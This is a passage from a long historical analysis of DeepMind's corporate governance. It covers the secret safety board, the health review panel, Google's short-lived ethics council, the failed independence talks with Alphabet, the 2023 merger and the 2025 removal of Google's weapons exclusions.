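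On 20 November 2015, fourteen weeks after the SpaceX meeting, Altman proposed that he, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever form the new laboratory's board. In emails that OpenAI later published, he wrote that the laboratory's bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity". Musk objected to other parts of the plan, mainly because it made the laboratory look like a subsidiary of Y Combinator. Nobody has published a clause giving DeepMind's safety board a comparable veto.

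OpenAI launched in December 2015 with $1bn in pledges from Musk, Hoffman, Thiel and others. It had recruited Sutskever from Google. Two of the three outsiders known to have attended DeepMind's safety board were now backing a laboratory that competed with DeepMind for researchers and also hoped to build AGI.

An overseer has to see unfinished work, including the parts that are going badly. DeepMind could not sensibly show this work to Musk and Hoffman once their own laboratory, OpenAI, could use what they learned. Their advice would also have been hard to trust. If Musk had told DeepMind to delay a project because it was dangerous, Hassabis would have had to wonder whether Musk wanted to give OpenAI time to catch up. DeepMind would have had good reason to ignore the advice even if it was sincere.

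Hassabis was soon arguing with Musk as a competitor. On 2 January 2016 he emailed Musk to congratulate him on landing a Falcon 9 rocket, then warned that OpenAI's plan to publish its work openly was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world (Internal Tech Emails, *Steve Jobs and hiring*, 2026). Musk discussed the message the same day with Sutskever, Altman and their colleague Greg Brockman. Sutskever thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment in the meantime. Musk answered "Yup". By February Musk was writing that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

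Nando de Freitas, who had reported to Hassabis at DeepMind, said after the emails became public that Musk and OpenAI's leaders had abused DeepMind's openness. "We opened our labs to all these people," he wrote, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024). He was defending his old employer against insulting remarks in those emails and did not mention the safety board. Still, Musk had joined a board meant to oversee DeepMind while he was helping to plan its rival, and no account records whether he told the other members.

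### A board that nobody would describe

After the sale, senior people at DeepMind publicly confirmed that the safety board existed and cited it as one way the company was leading on ethics. In January 2017, the Guardian reported that it had asked both companies about the board several times and had received one answer on the record. DeepMind had consistently refused to name the members, say what they discussed or confirm that they had officially met. The SpaceX meeting had taken place seventeen months earlier. In April 2019, The Verge reported that DeepMind had still never revealed who was on its board or what they did.

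A few weeks before that, Hodson had published his source's claim that all three founders sat on the board. His article describes the board as a working institution with legal authority over DeepMind's future AGI, while the Times describes one that met only once, in 2015. Both accounts can be true if the panel's job under the Review Agreement begins only once AGI exists, because it could then go years without meeting and still keep its legal powers.

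There may also have been two bodies, an informal council of famous people that Page agreed to and a smaller panel that the lawyers had written into the contract. Isaacson's "safety council" sounds more like the first and Hodson's "Ethics Board" more like the second. Or there may have been a single board whose membership changed after Musk and Hoffman backed OpenAI. The published evidence is not enough to establish which account is correct.

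The evidence supports only the conclusion that Google set up a board of some kind and that it met at least once. No journalist or former employee has publicly described a decision it made. DeepMind's staff told the truth when they said a board existed, but they left a misleading impression, because most people who hear that a company has an ethics board will assume it meets regularly. Even under a sound contract, somebody has to notice that a system has become AGI or is about to. A dormant panel would be badly placed to do that because its members would never see the research.

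DeepMind had much less reason to keep the board members' names secret than to keep their discussions private. Privacy lets members of such a board speak more freely and lets the company show them unpublished work. If DeepMind had published the names in August 2015, anyone could have asked that December why two of the members were funding a competitor.

### The health panel and the Royal Free

DeepMind was far more open about the oversight of its medical work. In February 2016 it created a division called DeepMind Health under Suleyman. Its main product was Streams, a program to warn doctors when a patient was getting worse, for which DeepMind would earn a performance-based fee. Because the work required sensitive patient records, Suleyman set up an Independent Review Panel of well-known people from British health care and technology. Julian Huppert, a former Liberal Democrat MP, led the panel,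 and its members included Mike Bracken, who had run the British government's digital service.

The panel could investigate the division's work and publish its findings, but it had no power to stop DeepMind from doing anything. Huppert told Hodson that its members could speak openly because they had no duty of confidentiality, and that this made for "more radical governance" than Bracken had expected. Members did have more freedom than company directors, since they could criticise DeepMind in the newspapers and stay on, while a director who disagrees with a decision usually has to keep quiet about it or resign.

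The most serious problem at DeepMind Health began before the panel existed. In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, agreed to give DeepMind the records of about 1.6m patients, which the company used to test Streams. Hodson, then at New Scientist, revealed the scale of the arrangement in 2016. In July 2017 Britain's Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, found that the Royal Free, which was legally responsible for the data, had broken the law, partly because it had not properly told patients how it would use their records. The Commissioner did not rule against DeepMind.

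The panel could not have prevented the agreement, which predated it. But it was a journalist who exposed the problem and a public regulator who made the hospital promise changes. The regulator could do this because she had legal authority over the hospital, whereas the panel existed because Suleyman had invited its members. The case did not deter DeepMind's customers, and by the end of 2017 Suleyman had signed agreements with four large NHS hospitals.

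Bracken resigned in December 2017. Several people familiar with the event told Hodson anonymously that he worried the panel was more window-dressing than oversight. He had asked Suleyman to give its members the accountability and powers of non-executive directors, and Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind's spokesperson had "no recollection" of this.

Bracken was asking for a great deal. A non-executive director does not run the company day to day, but votes on its most important decisions, can demand information from its managers and has legal duties to the company. A founder might reasonably hesitate to give such powers to volunteers with other jobs. Google owned DeepMind, so it could presumably have removed directors who opposed it. Still, a vote would have forced DeepMind or Google to overrule the panel openly rather than quietly ignore its report.

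The panel's June 2018 report reads as serious scrutiny. Its members warned that DeepMind Health might gain excessive monopoly power and wanted the company to be clearer about how it meant to make money. They also urged the division to entrench its separation from Alphabet, Google's parent company since 2015, so that its commitments would last. They had identified the main weakness in DeepMind's promises, which was that Alphabet could change the arrangements whenever it liked.

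Google did so five months later. On 8 November 2018 it announced a new division, Google Health, and five days later it was announced that DeepMind Health would become part of Google's health efforts. Documents released under freedom of information law show that DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services".

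DeepMind told Hodson that no contract had yet moved to Google, and that none would without the hospital's consent. It added that the change did not mean Google could use the data to provide "other Google products or services". Because of the word "other", this assurance did not cover Streams, which was itself becoming a Google service. Its patients' data would therefore be associated with at least one Google product, which Suleyman had said would never happen. The hospitals' right to refuse was a real protection, but it came from their contracts with DeepMind, not from the panel.

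In April 2019, after the takeover, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was closing the panel, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*. The Journal's headline, reproduced in Slashdot's *Google Quietly Disbanded Another AI Review Board Following Disagreements*, suggests that the panel's members and the company had disagreed.

### From research fellows to Google's outside council

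In October 2017, between the Commissioner's ruling and Bracken's resignation, the company launched DeepMind Ethics & Society, a unit to research the social effects of AI. It appointed several fellows as independent advisers, including Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher known for his work on the dangers of superintelligence. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, in *Artificial intelligence, ethics and public confidence*, quoted DeepMind's statement that the fellows would "help provide oversight", but DeepMind did not say that they could delay a project.

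In March 2019, Google announced its own outside council, which Suleyman had helped set up. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2023 that this had taken two years. He said the members would have no legal power to block a technology or investigate beyond their remit, and would depend on what Google and DeepMind chose to show them, but he still thought the council was a significant first step. Strategic Finance's *The "Don't Be Evil" Company* says the council's remit covered Google's subsidiaries, including DeepMind.

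Piper (2019), in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, reported that the council would have had eight members (Suleyman remembers nine) and met four times that year. It was to consider how AI might help authoritarian states, why algorithms produce worse results for some groups of people than for others, and whether Google should work on military uses of AI. The council would not have got far with any of these in four meetings, though only one meeting of DeepMind's safety board is known.

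The council lasted just over a week. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's digest of Piper's report, states that thousands of Google employees signed a petition to remove her over her comments about transgender people and her organisation's scepticism about climate change. Others objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. According to Suleyman, campaigners then pressed the remaining members to leave, arguing that anyone who stayed was condoning James's views. Three resigned, and James eventually did too. Google told Piper on 4 April that it was ending the council.

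Suleyman called this "a complete travesty" and blamed the "cancel culture" of the time, though he conceded that James's past remarks had been transphobic, homophobic and quite serious. The employees' complaint also concerned the council's work. The council was going to advise on whether algorithms treat minorities unfairly, and it is reasonable to ask whether someone with James's record would judge that well. Similarly, the head of a drone company might have a financial interest in the council's advice on military work. But a council whose members all agreed with Google's staff would have had little standing with the rest of the country. Google could have replaced one or two members and carried on, but it abandoned the whole project.

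### Unwilling companies or unreliable outsiders

Suleyman spent much of his decade at DeepMind trying to bring in outside oversight. Looking back in 2023, he called it a painful exercise and said, "Naturally, power doesn't want that." He then blamed the people who had brought down the 2019 council. The two explanations differ over whether oversight failed because the companies wanted the credit for having overseers but avoided giving them anything to do, or because the outsiders cared more about their own reputations or projects than about the dull work of oversight.

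The second explanation has some support. Musk was already preparing a rival laboratory when he hosted the safety board, and Hoffman soon helped fund it. The members who left Google's council did so within days, before its first meeting. They gave up whatever influence they might have had, and one effect was to protect their reputations. Even Bracken's resignation can be read this way, since the panel he left published its most pointed criticism six months later.

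The health panel is the best case for telling the two explanations apart, because most of its outside members did their job. They stayed after Bracken left, published a critical report and asked for the protection DeepMind Health most needed. Google still absorbed the division and closed the panel. If unreliable members had been the main problem, this panel should have done much better than the others. Its criticism was better, but its advice on separation from Alphabet had no visible effect.

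The companies' reluctance probably also made the outsiders less reliable. A member who cannot vote can exert pressure only by complaining in public or resigning. Resigning is also the best way to protect one's reputation, so it is hard to tell whether someone has quit on principle or to avoid embarrassment. Ben Wagner, an academic, told The Verge in April 2019 that most companies' ethics principles were "non-binding" and had no institution behind them, so a company could agree that an issue was important and carry on as before. The same was true of the health panel and the 2019 council. The safety board may have been different if the Review Agreement really gave it control of AGI, but nobody has publicly described an attempt to use that power.

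Suleyman's behavior is hard to reconcile with either explanation. He wanted outside oversight more than almost anyone at DeepMind or Google, yet, if Hodson's sources are right, he laughed off the one request that would have given outsiders a vote. He may have thought Google would never allow it, or he may have preferred overseers who could advise him but not outvote him.

DeepMind did later set up a review body, the Institutional Review Committee. According to Fortune (2022), it met every two weeks and talked to research teams throughout their projects, working "more like a consultancy" than a final checkpoint. It could therefore raise problems while teams still had time to fix them, which yearly reports and quarterly meetings don't do well. Its members were senior leaders from across DeepMind, and Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief operating officer, always chaired it.

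## The failed negotiations for independence from Google (2015–2021)

DeepMind's founders also tried to change Google's ownership of the company, which made all these panels weak. They began talking to Google about independence in 2015, the year of the safety board's meeting at SpaceX, and kept trying until Google ended the talks in April 2021. Mallaby reports that DeepMind code-named the effort Project Mario.

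By Mallaby's account, DeepMind and Google twice got as far as a term sheet, which lists the main points of a deal for lawyers to turn into a contract later. Term sheets are usually not binding, and neither of these became a contract.

Most of what the public knows about the talks comes from Mallaby's book, published in March 2026, and from Parmy Olson, who reported the end of the talks in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021. Her book *Supremacy*, published in Lithuanian as *Dominavimas* (Olson, 2025), gives a longer account. The two writers describe many of the same proposals but put them in a different order.

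### An Alphabet company with a board of nine

From 2015, Google's parent company, Alphabet, also owned several younger businesses that ran separately from Google. Google's self-driving car project, now called Waymo, soon became one of them, and Hassabis wanted the same for DeepMind. According to Olson, Alphabet's executives made the offer more than two years after the acquisition. Alphabet would still own DeepMind, but DeepMind would no longer be part of Google and would report its own profits and losses.

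Mallaby reports that by the summer of 2016 the two sides had a term sheet for a semi-independent company with nine directors: three from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Olson describes a board divided the same way. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman would represent DeepMind, and Page, Brin and Sundar Pichai, who became Google's chief executive in 2015, would represent the parent company. The other three would be independent commercial directors, and the board would decide by majority vote.

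DeepMind and Alphabet would each have had three of the nine directors, so either side would have needed two of the three independents for a majority. If DeepMind's directors had wanted to hold back a system they thought dangerous and Alphabet's had wanted to sell it, the independents would have decided the outcome. This would have been a large change from the safety board, where the outsiders could only argue with Page and Schmidt. But it depended on who chose the independents, because Alphabet would have had a majority if it could pick two of them.

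Under British company law, Alphabet could have removed directors on the 3-3-3 board who outvoted it, provided it kept all the shares. Lawyers can guard against this, for example by giving the founders special shares that carry extra votes on any proposal to remove them. Without such an arrangement, the board would have lasted only as long as Alphabet was willing to be outvoted sometimes.

The plan met opposition before anyone could test it. People familiar with the talks have said that senior Alphabet executives, including finance chief Ruth Porat, thought AI was too strategic to let go. They also pointed out that Waymo could expect many kinds of customers, whereas DeepMind had only Google. According to Mallaby, Pichai resisted the plan in November 2016. Olson writes that Google's leaders withdrew the offer because AI and DeepMind had become more important than ever to Google's business.

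DeepMind's success at the board game Go gave Google more reason to keep it. In March 2016 its program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, and more than 200 million people watched. Google then wanted a second match in China, where it hoped to do business again after leaving in 2010. Olson reports that Hassabis was uneasy, since another win would look like a machine crushing people and a loss would undercut the victory in Korea. He agreed to a match using a new version of AlphaGo that ran on a single computer with a Google chip. It won all three games in May 2017, but the Chinese authorities blocked the broadcast. Google got little from the trip beyond further evidence of DeepMind's value.

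### Five billion dollars to walk away

Mallaby reports that the founders also looked for a way to leave Google. They collected $5bn in outside pledges, including $1bn from Reid Hoffman, who had attended the safety board and then backed OpenAI.

The founders could not have taken DeepMind with them if they left, because Google owned the shares and therefore the company's name, its offices and at least most of its code. They would have had to resign, start a new laboratory and hope that the researchers followed. The threat to leave was serious, since Google had bought DeepMind largely for its staff, but carrying it out would have been very disruptive. The new laboratory would have had to rebuild its software, and Google would have kept DeepMind and could have hired replacements.

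The $5bn in pledges also probably would not have been enough. DeepMind lost £477m (about $660m) in 2019, and at that rate the pledges would have lasted seven or eight years. But Google's payments for some of DeepMind's work had reduced that loss, and they would presumably have stopped. Costs then rose quickly. DeepMind's British filings show operating expenses of more than $9.6bn over the five years to 2024, or nearly $2bn a year. At that rate, $5bn would have lasted about two and a half years. The founders would then have been looking for investors again, in competition with OpenAI and Google.

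Another drawback of Hoffman's money was that a laboratory leaving Google to escape one company's interests would have received a fifth of its funds from a supporter of its rival. He may well have wanted several careful laboratories to exist, which is a good reason to fund two. Even so, the new laboratory would have needed rules about what its donors could see, and this had already proved awkward with the safety board.

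The founders never used the pledges. In 2017 Pichai proposed a plan of his own, and the founders kept negotiating. The threat of a walkout may have prompted his offer, but the timing doesn't prove it, and Google had other reasons to keep its best-known scientists happy.

### The search for income

DeepMind would have had more freedom if it could pay for itself. Suleyman wanted to show that it could, and Olson reports that he set up a unit called Applied to find uses for reinforcement learning in health care, energy and robotics. A separate team of about twenty researchers, DeepMind for Google, worked on Google's products, including YouTube's recommendations and ad targeting. According to a person familiar with the agreements, Google promised DeepMind half of the money these improvements generated. A former employee said that about two thirds of the projects were useful to Google.

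A share of the gains is a reasonable way to pay a laboratory, but the gains have to be measured. If YouTube earns more after a change to its recommendations, some of the increase may come from new videos, more viewers or a better year for advertising. Google can isolate the effect of the change by showing the old recommendations to some viewers and the new ones to others, then comparing what each group watches. However, Google would run that test on its own service, and DeepMind would have little choice but to accept the result.

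Every improvement DeepMind made to YouTube or to Google's advertisements strengthened its claim to be a real business. It also gave Google another reason to keep the laboratory, an effect Suleyman can't have wanted.

Financial trading looked like a way for DeepMind to earn its own money, because a working trading program needs neither a sales force nor a parent company's products. In December 2015 DeepMind's leaders met a team from BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, in London to discuss using AI to trade. People who know about the meeting say that Hassabis compared DeepMind to the Apollo programme, with a mission to solve intelligence and then everything else. One of them thought the talk of markets that followed sounded rather grubby. The two companies kept discussing a project they called DeepTick, but DeepMind eventually decided to do the research alone.

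More than twenty DeepMind researchers and engineers worked on the trading program. Former employees say that financial markets proved difficult even for AI, although one recalled simulations in which the program sometimes beat the market. Beating the market is much easier in a simulation than with real money, because a program can find coincidental patterns in old prices, and a large trade moves the price of whatever it buys. Hassabis had other priorities, and DeepMind disbanded the team.

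Successful trading would not have settled who owned DeepMind. Alphabet wholly owned the company, so any trading profits would have belonged to Alphabet until DeepMind became independent. The profits would have helped the founders' case by answering the complaint that DeepMind had only one customer. That complaint remained true. DeepMind recorded more than $7.8bn of revenue over the five years to 2024, all of it from other parts of Alphabet.

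### A company without shareholders

The founders' most ambitious idea was for DeepMind to have no owner. According to Olson, they wanted it to become a "global interest company", a new kind of organisation that would have no shareholders, follow a charter and look a little like a United Nations agency. They chose this over an ordinary nonprofit of the kind that Sam Altman was setting up at OpenAI. They hired investment bankers and two London law firms, and consulted a leading business lawyer who had worked on deals for Shell, Vodafone and the mining company BHP Billiton.

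English law already has a form close to this, the company limited by guarantee. In an ordinary company, shares give investors a claim on the profits, which the company can pay out as dividends, and votes, which they can use to appoint or remove directors and change the company's rules. Investors can also sell their shares, so control can pass to someone the founders have never met.

A company limited by guarantee has members instead of shareholders. Each member guarantees to pay a small sum, often £1, if the company fails. The members have no shares to sell, and the company normally keeps any surplus for its own work. Many charities and clubs use this form.

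The members of a company limited by guarantee can still vote to remove the directors and, with a large enough majority, to rewrite the company's rules. The company can require a larger majority than usual to change an important rule, such as a ban on weapons work, but the members can still change it if they all agree. If Alphabet were the only member, it could change every rule on its own, almost exactly as a sole shareholder could. This structure would have freed DeepMind only if most of its members were outside Google's control.

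According to Olson, DeepMind would have had six trustees besides its operating board of nine. They would be fully independent of Google and keep the company to its social and ethical mission. DeepMind would publish their decisions and names, which it never did for the safety board. The founders approached a former US vice-president, a former CIA director and Barack Obama, and a well-informed source told Olson that several of the candidates agreed. It is hard to know how much the trustees could have done. Six eminent people with other jobs might have followed DeepMind's research closely, or they might have met only once.

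A company without shares also has trouble raising money because it cannot sell part of itself to investors, and it cannot offer its scientists shares that might make them rich. DeepMind would need a grant, and Google was the only likely source of one that large. In return, Google would get an exclusive licence to use DeepMind's inventions. Olson describes the licence as covering inventions that would improve Google's search business. DeepMind would put most of its people and money into medicine, health care and the climate.

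In her account, Alphabet also keeps some of DeepMind's shares, which is impossible in a company without shares. The founders may have changed their plans between drafts, or they may have planned two linked companies, one with shares and one without. Some people who described the scheme years later may also have used "shares" loosely. The difference matters because a large shareholder has votes and a licensee does not.

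### The announcement in Scotland

Mallaby reports that Pichai's 2017 plan was to split DeepMind along an existing division. The researchers working on Google's products could stay with Google, while the hundreds working on AGI moved to a more independent organization. Google would keep the part of the laboratory that improved its products. The founders would separate AGI from the daily demands of advertising and search, but they would lose the work that brought in DeepMind's income.

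Hassabis and Suleyman thought the matter settled enough to tell the staff. They brought more than 300 people to a rented hotel and conference centre in a remote part of Scotland. Olson dates the event to May 2017 but also puts it a few weeks after AlphaGo's match in China at the end of that month, so it may have been in June. The founders announced that DeepMind would become a global interest company, with a mission like that of the United Nations or the Gates Foundation, and that Google would have an exclusive licence. They expected to complete the separation by September 2017.

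People who were there told Olson that the staff were delighted at the prospect of earning technology-company salaries while working for a charitable purpose. But Google then reopened the terms, according to Mallaby, and September passed without a separation. Managers kept telling the staff that it was six months away.

The founders had told everyone to keep the plan secret, even from colleagues. Staff sometimes had to call it "watermelon" or discuss it only on the encrypted messaging app Signal. According to former employees, some managers advised them not to mention it on Google's own services, such as Gmail. This was sensible if they feared that Google might read their messages, but it shows how little DeepMind and Google trusted each other, even though Google was supposed to grant DeepMind its independence.

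DeepMind also created problems for itself. Suleyman wanted legally binding rules for what Google could do with the technology, but Olson reports that neither he nor the other leaders could explain how they would work. Nobody could say clearly whether DeepMind could take Google to court if Google later used a DeepMind program for military purposes. Managers asked the staff to draft guidelines against using AI to violate human rights or for "bad purposes" in general, but nobody could say what a bad purpose was.

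This gap was serious because a court can enforce a promise only if it can tell when somebody has broken it. A ban on building software that aims weapons is fairly clear, but a ban on bad purposes leaves the two sides to argue about every case, and the richer side can usually afford to argue for longer. A licence could have solved part of the problem by listing forbidden uses and letting DeepMind withdraw its technology if Google broke the terms, but DeepMind would have had to enforce those terms against the company that funded it.

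The negotiations also took up time that DeepMind's leaders might have spent on ethics. In 2017 they told Wired that a small ethics team would grow to 25 people within a year. It reached only about 15, and a former executive told Olson this was because the leadership was too absorbed in separating from Google. By 2020, fewer than a dozen of DeepMind's nearly one thousand employees worked on ethics. These figures leave out technical safety researchers, so they understate DeepMind's concern about AGI. Even so, the founders seem to have spent more effort on who would control the technology than on what the controllers should forbid.

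### The $15bn term sheet

According to Mallaby, the two sides had another term sheet in 2018. Google would give DeepMind $15bn over ten years, and DeepMind would become an independent research company. Olson reports the same grant, citing a person familiar with the document. Hassabis told colleagues more than once that Pichai himself had signed it, which he took as evidence that Google was serious this time.

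The grant would have been large even for Google, at $1.5bn a year, more than twice DeepMind's loss in 2019. DeepMind would have known its budget years ahead, which is rare for a laboratory. But its actual expenses from 2020 to 2024 averaged more than $1.9bn a year, so the grant would have left a gap unless DeepMind grew more slowly or found other income.

The ten-year grant would also have ended in about 2028, the year by which Legg had given human-level AI an even chance. If his forecast was right, DeepMind would have needed a new agreement with Google to guarantee its independence just as its machines were becoming extraordinarily valuable and, in the founders' view, dangerous.

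Google backed away after April 2018, and the deal collapsed. Because a term sheet is normally not binding, DeepMind could not make Google carry it out. The founders had good reason to take the signed term sheet seriously, since executives do not usually sign one for $15bn without serious intent. But by signing it, Google had committed only to further talks, not to providing the money.

### Why Google wanted to keep it

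Google had a strong case for refusing to give DeepMind independence. By 2018 it depended on machine learning to rank search results, recommend videos and choose advertisements, and DeepMind employed some of the best researchers in the field. An exclusive licence would have let Google use what those researchers had already invented, but not decide what they worked on next. If a competitor had developed a better way to search the internet, Google would have had to ask for help from a company whose charter put medicine and climate change first and whose board could refuse.

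Google had also bought the company for about £400m, making the founders rich, then covered years of losses and supplied the computers that made AlphaGo possible. Alphabet's directors, who are responsible for its shareholders' money, would have had to explain to those shareholders why they were giving away a laboratory and then paying it $1.5bn a year to be independent. The licence was worth something, but Google already had the right to use DeepMind's work without one, except for any uses the 2014 promises ruled out.

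DeepMind's scientists were the hardest part for Google to give up, because they could not be copied like code and could work for only one laboratory at a time. Google was already competing with OpenAI for such researchers. An independent DeepMind might have become another competitor, and if its charter or trustees had later changed, Google would have trained and funded a rival.

There was also a moral argument for Google's side. The founders said that no single company should control AGI, but they were asking for three seats on the board themselves, and nobody had elected them either. Olson writes that some DeepMind employees wondered whether the founders believed they could keep using Google's money to build AGI while holding on to control of it. She asks whether they wanted to prevent misuse or to stay in charge. Both seem likely, since people who think they are unusually careful with a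 dangerous technology will naturally want to control it.

The proposed trustees were the best answer to this objection, since they would have worked in public and had no stake in the founders' careers. One large weakness in the case for refusing is that Google agreed to one term sheet and then another, even though AI was already central to its business in the summer of 2016 and DeepMind was already expensive. The charitable explanation is that Google's leaders disagreed. Page was fond of the founders and promised to help them. Olson thinks that Pichai, who had to run the business, had neither the time nor, probably, much wish to help one of Google's most valuable units leave. A less charitable explanation is that Google lost nothing by negotiating, and that the talks kept the scientists from leaving.

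### The last talks

In August 2019 DeepMind put Suleyman on leave after complaints about how he treated staff, and in December he moved to a job at Google. He had been the founder most determined to put legal limits on what Google could do with DeepMind's technology, so his removal probably weakened DeepMind's side of the talks. Page also stepped down as head of Alphabet that December, and Pichai, who had resisted the 2016 plan, replaced him. The founders had lost their most sympathetic listener and now needed Pichai's approval for any deal.

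DeepMind's leaders nonetheless sought independence from Google. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, summarised the Wall Street Journal's report on the options they proposed. These included a partial spin-out, which would make DeepMind a separate company in which Alphabet kept a stake, and a legal structure that nonprofit groups use. Alphabet called off the negotiations in late April 2021, and DeepMind told its staff.

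The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021), citing the Journal, says the founders believed that one company should not control the powerful AI they were working on. Google replied that a nonprofit structure made no sense when it had put so much money into DeepMind. A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the company had "discussed and explored different structures within the Alphabet group" and now had "operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support".

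This statement, one of the few parts of the story that come from the company itself, confirms that the talks took place but makes them sound routine. "Within the Alphabet group" fits the plan for an Alphabet company, but it is a strange description of a company without shareholders. The founders had been asking for the power to refuse Google something it wanted, whereas "operational autonomy" is the freedom to run the laboratory from day to day, which Google had never seriously disputed.

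### Whose account to believe

The Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind had asked for independence and Google had refused. According to the books, Google said yes several times. In *AI's Journey from Good Intentions to Supremacy and Exploitation*, a summary of her book published by Next Big Idea Club, Olson writes that Hassabis even got Google to agree to let DeepMind become something like a non-governmental organisation. Both accounts can be true, since Google could agree to a non-binding document and reject the contract. Saying only that Google refused leaves out four years in which the founders had reason to think they were about to succeed.

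The two books differ on several points.

| | Mallaby | Olson |
|---|---|---|
| Board of nine | Part of the 2016 plan for an Alphabet company | Part of a later plan, after Google withdrew that offer |
| $15bn term sheet | 2018, after the event in Scotland | Before the event in Scotland |
| Code name | Project Mario | "Watermelon", at least among staff |
| Sources | Hassabis by name, and others | Mostly unnamed former employees and people familiar with the contracts |

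Mallaby had much better access because he interviewed Hassabis at length. Hassabis took part in the negotiations and could presumably look up the dates, but he was also the main character in the story and an employee of Google, the other side in the negotiations. He ran Google DeepMind when the book came out and moved from chief executive to chairman in August 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). He had reasons to show that he had fought hard for safety and to avoid embarrassing Pichai.

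Olson's sources mostly had no such position to protect, but many of them saw the talks from a distance. They are less reliable on what the executives had agreed by a particular month than on what managers told the staff in Scotland and how long everybody waited afterwards. One small sign of this is that her description of the board calls Page the chief executive of Alphabet and Pichai Google's head of products, although Pichai no longer held that job by the time Page was running Alphabet. Those job titles belong to 2015, which fits Mallaby's early date for the board better than Olson's later one.

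His date for the $15bn is also more likely to be right, though the evidence is thinner. He describes two term sheets, one from 2016 and one from 2018, and a source who remembered both could easily have confused them. However, the founders told their staff in 2017 that the separation would be complete by September, which would have been reckless without some agreement about money. Google may have promised the money informally before then and put it in writing a year later. Both writers nonetheless report a $15bn grant that never materialised. Hassabis and the disappointed former employees would have different motives for telling this story, so their agreement is fairly good evidence for it.

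### The review body of 2021

When the talks ended, the Journal reported that an ethics board "staffed mostly by senior Google executives" would oversee DeepMind's future work. The Verge identified it as the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review board. The report did not say what had happened to the safety board promised in 2014.

Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) describes how the council worked. Product teams first checked their own projects against the AI Principles, which Google had published in 2018. Specialist committees reviewed the harder cases and could refer the hardest to the council, a rotating group of senior product, research and business executives. The council also set policies that affected several Google products.

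In 2018 the executives' council backed a proposal that Google's cloud business should not sell general-purpose facial recognition until the company had worked through the technical and policy questions, even though the product could have made money. Google later released a much narrower tool for recognising celebrities, after the council had approved it. On this evidence the council was more useful than the safety board, because it met, knew what the company was building, and had members with the authority to stop a product.

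The council's members worked for Google and applied rules that Google had written. A council like that can stop one team from embarrassing the rest of the company, but it is much less likely to stop the company from doing something its chief executive badly wants. The founders had worried about this when they asked for a board in 2014. Google's executives also could not easily judge whether their own employer ought to control AGI.

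In 2021 the council considered large language models, programs that learn to write by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. It decided that research on them could "continue cautiously", but that Google should not launch one without a full review under its AI Principles.

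## The merger, the end of the weapons ban and the Pentagon contract (2021–2026)

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, in November 2022. Google's leaders feared for their search business and declared a "code red", according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Within four months Google had released its own chatbot, Bard. On 20 April 2023 Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain and put Hassabis in charge of the combined unit, Google DeepMind.

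Pichai said that one team backed by Google's computers would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI", Fortune (2023) reported. Jeff Dean, who had run Google's AI research, became the company's chief scientist and gave up his management role, according to two unnamed people.

### One laboratory inside Google

The merger came almost exactly two years after Alphabet ended the talks about independence. Hassabis now ran both of Google's main AI laboratories, with far more staff and a stronger claim on the company's computers. In exchange, he lost most of the autonomy from Google that the founders had spent six years trying to increase. Pichai's 2017 plan would have separated AGI research from product work, but the merger put both in one unit. Its main project was Gemini, a family of models that Google sells to businesses and builds into its own products.

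In 2024 the team behind the Gemini app also joined the laboratory. Google's *The AI opportunity* said the move would improve "feedback loops" and speed up the deployment of new models. Hassabis may have welcomed it, since he could now use the same model to compete with OpenAI and work towards AGI. But it left no obvious way to separate the AGI research from the business later.

The merger also made the military ban very hard to apply. Hassabis had described it as covering technology "coming out of DeepMind", which made some sense when DeepMind was one of several laboratories. After April 2023, Google's most important AI model, Gemini, came out of Google DeepMind. If the ban covered the merged laboratory, Google could not sell Gemini to any army or spy agency, even for translating documents. Otherwise, it applied only to a shrinking number of old DeepMind programs. Neither company has published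 anything that cancels or amends the 2014 term, so outsiders cannot tell when it lapsed or whether the founders had to agree.

### The 2018 rules on weapons and what replaced them

Google had also adopted its own rules on weapons after a staff revolt in 2018. Its cloud business was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage to help choose targets. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that thousands of employees signed a petition, several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

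Google's 2018 AI Principles ruled out weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Turner, who quotes both passages, adds that DeepMind, Hassabis and Dean signed a public pledge that year to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human decision.

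The 2018 principles applied to the whole of Google, while the 2014 ban applied only to DeepMind's technology. But the ban ruled out all military and intelligence work, and the principles ruled out only some of it. A DeepMind program that scheduled repairs for army lorries would have broken the ban but not the principles. For anyone who cared mainly about weapons, the principles were a reasonable substitute. They were also public, but as company policy, they could be rewritten by Google without anyone else's agreement.

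Some of the laboratory's staff already thought that Google was ignoring its commitments. In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its workforce, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. TIME had revealed in April that Google sold services to Israel's defence ministry, and it reported the letter in August. The signatories wanted Google to cut off military users of DeepMind's technology and create a governing body to keep them from regaining access. The founders believed they had obtained something close to this when they sold the company ten years earlier.

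On 4 February 2025 Google removed the exclusions on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. The company replaced its list of forbidden uses with a general test. Hassabis described the test two months later, saying that the benefits have "got to substantially outweigh the risk of harm". He added that Google still had to respect international law and human rights.

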